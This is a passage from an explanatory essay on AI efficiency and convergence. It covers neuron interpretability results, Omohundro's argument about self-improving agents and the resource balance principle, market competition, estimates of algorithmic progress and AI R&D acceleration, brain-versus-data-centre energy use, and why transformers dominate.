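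Using a description of a neuron to predict when it fires is a better test than judging whether the description sounds plausible. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, used short written descriptions to predict whether each neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. The paper also reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one type of neuron in a Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

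inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more of them. Larger models are therefore more selective but use more neurons for each token. This doesn't settle how much spare capacity they have in Yamins and Nayebi's sense, since different tokens use different neurons.

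Most of this evidence concerns entanglement rather than fracture. If each neuron in a large model has one clear function, the model does not badly mix unrelated concepts within its neurons. But it could still use one set of neurons to count pencils and another to count chickens, with every neuron easy to interpret. Research at Anthropic in 2025, which Kumar and colleagues cite, found a similar arrangement in Claude's arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. Researchers could understand both paths, but neither was the column-by-column addition that children learn at school.

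## AI systems in use: competition, cost and efficiency

The researchers who trained a network to draw a skull did not need to make it cheap to run, but a company that offers a model to millions of people pays for every chip and kilowatt-hour. There are two separate arguments that AI systems will become efficient. One, from Steve Omohundro, is about agents that redesign themselves. The other is economic and is about competition between the companies that sell AI.

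### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro presented his argument in talks in 2007 and in a paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, in 2008. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The argument has four premises:

1. The robot has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Resources help. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, lists space, time, matter and usable energy as the resources behind anything a system might want to do.
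3. The robot can detect waste, which requires an accurate model of its own design.
4. It can change that design, and the change is worth its cost.

Omohundro (2013) supports the fourth premise in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointing out that an improvement takes resources only once but benefits the system for the rest of its life. If a better search algorithm takes *C* hours of computing time to find and install, and then saves *s* hours a day for *T* days, it is worth having when *sT* > *C*. A robot that will run for a week should ignore an improvement that needs a month to save as much time as it took to make. Omohundro (2009) accepts this limit in *AGI-08 Talk*, saying that a system will remove its flaws if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

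Inconsistent preferences can cause waste. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles for ever, wasting fuel. Economists have proved that an agent without such inconsistencies acts as if it is maximising a numerical score, called expected utility. But the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that almost any behaviour maximises some score, since the driver might enjoy driving. The theorem therefore can't establish the first premise, that a system has a goal for which saving resources is useful.

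In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) also works out how an efficient system should divide a limited resource. Suppose two programs share 90 gigabytes of memory, and their running times are 4/*x*₁ and 1/*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their shares in gigabytes. The total time is shortest when an extra gigabyte would save the same amount of time in either program, so 4/*x*₁² = 1/*x*₂². The first program should get 60 gigabytes and the second 30. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to organs, companies and cities as well as software.

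The principle covers only resources that matter to the goal. For example, Omohundro expects common concepts to get short words, but the artificial agents trained by Chaabouni and colleagues used long messages for common items until the researchers penalised length. The principle also determines the best proportions between a system's parts, but it doesn't determine which parts the system should have. A body's heart must be the right size for its lungs, but an electric car can satisfy the principle without having either organ.

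Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will converge on a way of making decisions, with explicit goals, separate beliefs about the world, and consistent choices. Animals fit this description only partly. For example, he describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Natural selection removes such flaws only in situations that animals encounter, whereas a self-improving system could look for them in advance. If Omohundro is right, these systems should become less like animals in how they make decisions.

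In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expects physical forms that include structures with every atom in its planned place and reversible computation, which saves energy by not erasing information. These forms are not especially lifelike. Living cells do build precise molecules, but no known brain computes reversibly.

### Competition between companies

Markets can favour efficient AI even if no AI system has goals of its own. If two companies sell equally good answers and one produces them at half the cost, that company can lower its prices or spend the difference on research. Rivals that neither copy it nor find their own savings lose customers. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that this process works whether or not managers understand why their methods succeed, much as natural selection works without foresight.

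Alchian also stressed that a company needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible. A wasteful product can last for years if rival products are no better, or if investors cover the losses. Omohundro similarly argues that markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting.

Competition also reduces only the costs that the company or its customers pay. A data centre operator with very cheap electricity has little reason to save it, and pollution that affects only the neighbours doesn't appear in the operator's accounts. Markets therefore favour companies that produce more of what customers will buy for each dollar spent.

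Neither argument is a reason to expect a natural-looking form. A customer who wants a correct tax return doesn't care whether the software works like a brain. Some customers do pay for a voice that sounds human, but there the resemblance is part of the objective, not a by-product of efficiency.

### Who redesigns the models

Most AI models in use cannot redesign themselves, because their weights stay fixed while customers use them. The closest match to Omohundro's self-improving agent is a whole company, where people and AI models build the next model together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their successors.

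It is uncertain how much the models contribute. The evaluation organisation METR examined this at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80% of the past year's research speed-up there to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic had good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive.

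Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling only the labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. By this estimate, the fourth premise holds for the company, but redesign takes a lot of computing power as well as good ideas. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

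### More capability from the same training

Developers have been getting much more capability out of each unit of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of arithmetic operations in its training, *F*, as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

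where *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That figure is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three families of Meta models were 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, plus a 1.3-fold annual gain in the computation that a dollar of hardware buys. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that gains in algorithms and hardware multiply. Even with the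 threefold estimate, the combined gains would make a given capability almost four times cheaper to train each year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new capability records. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the largest models may have used more operations.

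IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their figures. This secrecy fits the market argument, since companies keep quiet about savings that give them an advantage. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also says in the report that computing power remains an important basis for AI research.

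These estimates count only the computation used in training. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Radar Digital attributes this to reinforcement learning, the second stage. Models trained to reason this way often write out many intermediate steps, which takes more computation per answer. A company can therefore become more efficient at training while its models become more expensive to run.

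Efficiency also depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example about mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. This design might save about 10% in a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient. Companies with different budgets could therefore have good reasons to choose different designs, just as different designs suit birds and airliners.

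Davidson also shows how growth in computing power can inflate a measured gain. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its previous year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The gain looks about threefold. But at the previous year's scale of 10^25 operations, the new algorithms might match a model that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to train, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson suspects the difference between the two estimates is similarly small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months.

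### The energy used by a brain and by a data centre

An adult brain uses about 20 watts. Whether AI hardware uses more energy than a brain depends on the task, as in the comparison between the albatross and the Boeing 747. AI hardware probably uses less to answer a short question in writing. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If someone spends five minutes typing a 200-word answer, their brain uses about 1.7 watt-hours, and their whole body uses several times as much.

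As with the robot dog RAIBO2, this comparison sets the machine's electricity use against the energy the brain gets from food. Generating the electricity from gas would take about 0.5 watt-hours of fuel, still less than the brain uses. The median prompt is also an easy case. A model that works on a piece of software for hours can use thousands of times as much energy.

The brain uses far less energy to learn than a large AI model does. It uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. A training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, would use about 100 gigawatt-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. That is nearly 30,000 times as much, although newer chips would reduce the gap. The estimate assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1,400 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

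But one training run can serve everyone who uses the model. The 100 gigawatt-hours add 1 watt-hour to each answer if the model gives 100 billion answers, and 0.1 watt-hours if it gives a trillion. People cannot copy a trained brain, so every child has to learn for themselves. However, a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours leave out the energy that evolution used.

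### When extra computation is worth the money

A buyer usually wants the most value after costs rather than the most output per joule. Suppose an AI model has a 40% chance of completing a task when it spends $1 on computation, and each doubling of the spending adds 5 percentage points. If the task is worth $1,000, each doubling adds $50 of expected value. The buyer gains by going from $32 to $64, which costs another $32, but would lose by going on to $128, which costs another $64. The best choice is therefore to spend $64 for a 70% chance of success.

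Spending $64 buys only about 0.01 expected successes per dollar, compared with 0.4 when spending $1, but it raises the expected profit from $399 to $636. If the task were worth only $10, each doubling of the spending would add 50 cents of expected value. Even the first doubling costs an extra $1, so the buyer should stop at $1.

This agrees with Omohundro's resource balance principle, under which an efficient system stops adding resources to one part when the next unit would be worth more elsewhere. It also extends Kokotajlo's point about why brains use so little energy. An animal cannot get ten times as much food for an important problem, and it has to keep feeding its brain when there is no problem to solve, whereas a company can rent extra chips for an afternoon.

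More efficient algorithms therefore may not save much energy. In the example, if algorithms became ten times as efficient, a 40% chance of success would cost 10 cents instead of $1, and the buyer should keep doubling the spending until it reached $51.20. The buyer would use only a fifth less computation than before, but the chance of success would rise from 70% to 85%. If the better results led buyers to give AI over 25% more tasks, total energy use would rise.

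### Why leading models share an architecture

Nearly all leading language models with published designs are transformers or close relatives. The makers of the best closed models no longer publish full designs, so the claim that those models are also transformers is partly an inference. Transformers could be common because they are the best solution, because companies copied the design, or because they suit the available chips.

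Copying is clearly part of the reason so many language models use transformers. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and within about a year both OpenAI and Google had built language models on it. Later developers started from those designs and from shared software. Because these models share an origin, they don't count as separate discoveries that transformers work best.

In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She called this the "hardware lottery". Deep neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the necessary arithmetic.

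The transformer suits graphics chips. During training it processes all the tokens of a passage at once by multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics chips can do thousands of these calculations in parallel. The recurrent networks it replaced had to process tokens one after another, which left much of the chip idle. Nvidia has since added circuits designed for transformers. The chips and the architecture now reinforce each other, as roads and wheels did, which makes it harder for another architecture to catch up.

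Brains and graphics chips have different hardware constraints. Brains store memories in the same connections that process signals, while graphics chips constantly move data between memory and processors. Most of a brain's neurons are quiet at any moment, but graphics chips work best when every part is busy with the same kind of calculation. If the conditional version of the convergence claim is right, models built for these chips should resemble one another more than they resemble brains, at least in mechanism.

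### Alternatives and hybrids

A fair test of the transformer would compare it with alternatives that have had equal investment in software and chips, but no such comparison exists. The transformer has a known weakness that gives companies a reason to try alternatives. Its attention step compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about *n*²/2 comparisons for *n* tokens. That is about half a million comparisons per layer for a text of 1,000 tokens, and half a trillion for a million tokens. The model also has to store data about every token it has processed.

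State-space models such as Mamba (2023) and the related method of linear attention instead keep a fixed-size summary of past tokens. Their computation grows in proportion to *n*, but the summary has to leave things out, so they are worse at retrieving an exact detail from far back. Several developers now combine these methods with full attention. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi Linear, which has three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. Only the full-attention layers need a growing store of past tokens, which cuts that store by up to 75%. Alibaba used the same ratio in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026.

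The matching ratio is weak evidence of convergence, because Moonshot refined a method that Alibaba had already used in another model. Against this trend, MiniMax, another Chinese company, used mostly linear attention in its models of early 2025 but returned to full attention that October. Its engineers said that the hybrid had fallen behind on complicated reasoning at large scale, and that the software for linear attention was less mature. The first reason suggests that full attention is better for some tasks, and the second is an example of the hardware lottery. Hybrids still show that the pure transformer is not the only competitive design.

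### A survey of removed components

Even if one architecture spread mainly by copying, its individual components might be better evidence of convergence. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a model and measure the change in performance, much as geneticists switch off a gene. Spiro compared published data on mutations with the 568 experiments that removed a whole component. The table shows some of the results. A gap of 0 would mean that two sets of effects had the same shape.

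| | Harmful | Beneficial | Gap in shape from the AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI components | 68% | 13% | – |
| The virus φ6 | 72% | 4% | 0.15 |
| Yeast | 60% | 3% | 0.09 |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 3% | 0.07 |

Spiro concludes that the fitness landscape, not the search process, determines the statistics of evolution. On this view, more of the AI changes were beneficial because humans directed the search, but this did not change the overall pattern.

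The match is weaker than it looks. Individual measurements were unavailable for most organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries. Spiro also rescaled each set to the same average and spread before comparing shapes, which removed two ways the sets could differ. The fruit fly is the closest match in shape but has a much smaller share of harmful changes than the AI models. Another measure of shape is 0.65 for AI, which Spiro describes as within the biological range, although the same paper gives that range as 0.2 to 0.6.

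A language model extracted 795 of the 935 AI results from papers. Of these, 15.3% were beneficial, compared with none of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand. Spiro attributes the difference to the narrow choice of experiments in the manual set. Extraction errors could also contribute, since misreading an error rate as an accuracy would make a harmful change look like an improvement. The published experiments also differ from random mutations. Researchers often run ablations, in which they remove a component they have added, to show that it is useful, and this favours harmful results.

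The statistical pattern may not be specific to evolution either. Spiro acknowledges that deliberate small changes to ordinary software also produce many minor effects and a few very damaging ones. Any machine with interdependent parts might behave this way.

The survey's most direct evidence of convergence is a list of 14 components that different groups invented three to five times each. They include attention, normalisation (which keeps a network's activity within a steady range) and gating (which controls how much of a signal passes through). Under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors, these three still had four separate origins each. Spiro treats the counts as upper limits because AI researchers read papers from other fields and attend the same conferences, whereas separate animal lineages cannot exchange designs.

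Spiro also likens attention to the camera eye because both gather information selectively. Their mechanisms have little in common, and that description is broad enough to fit a searchlight too.
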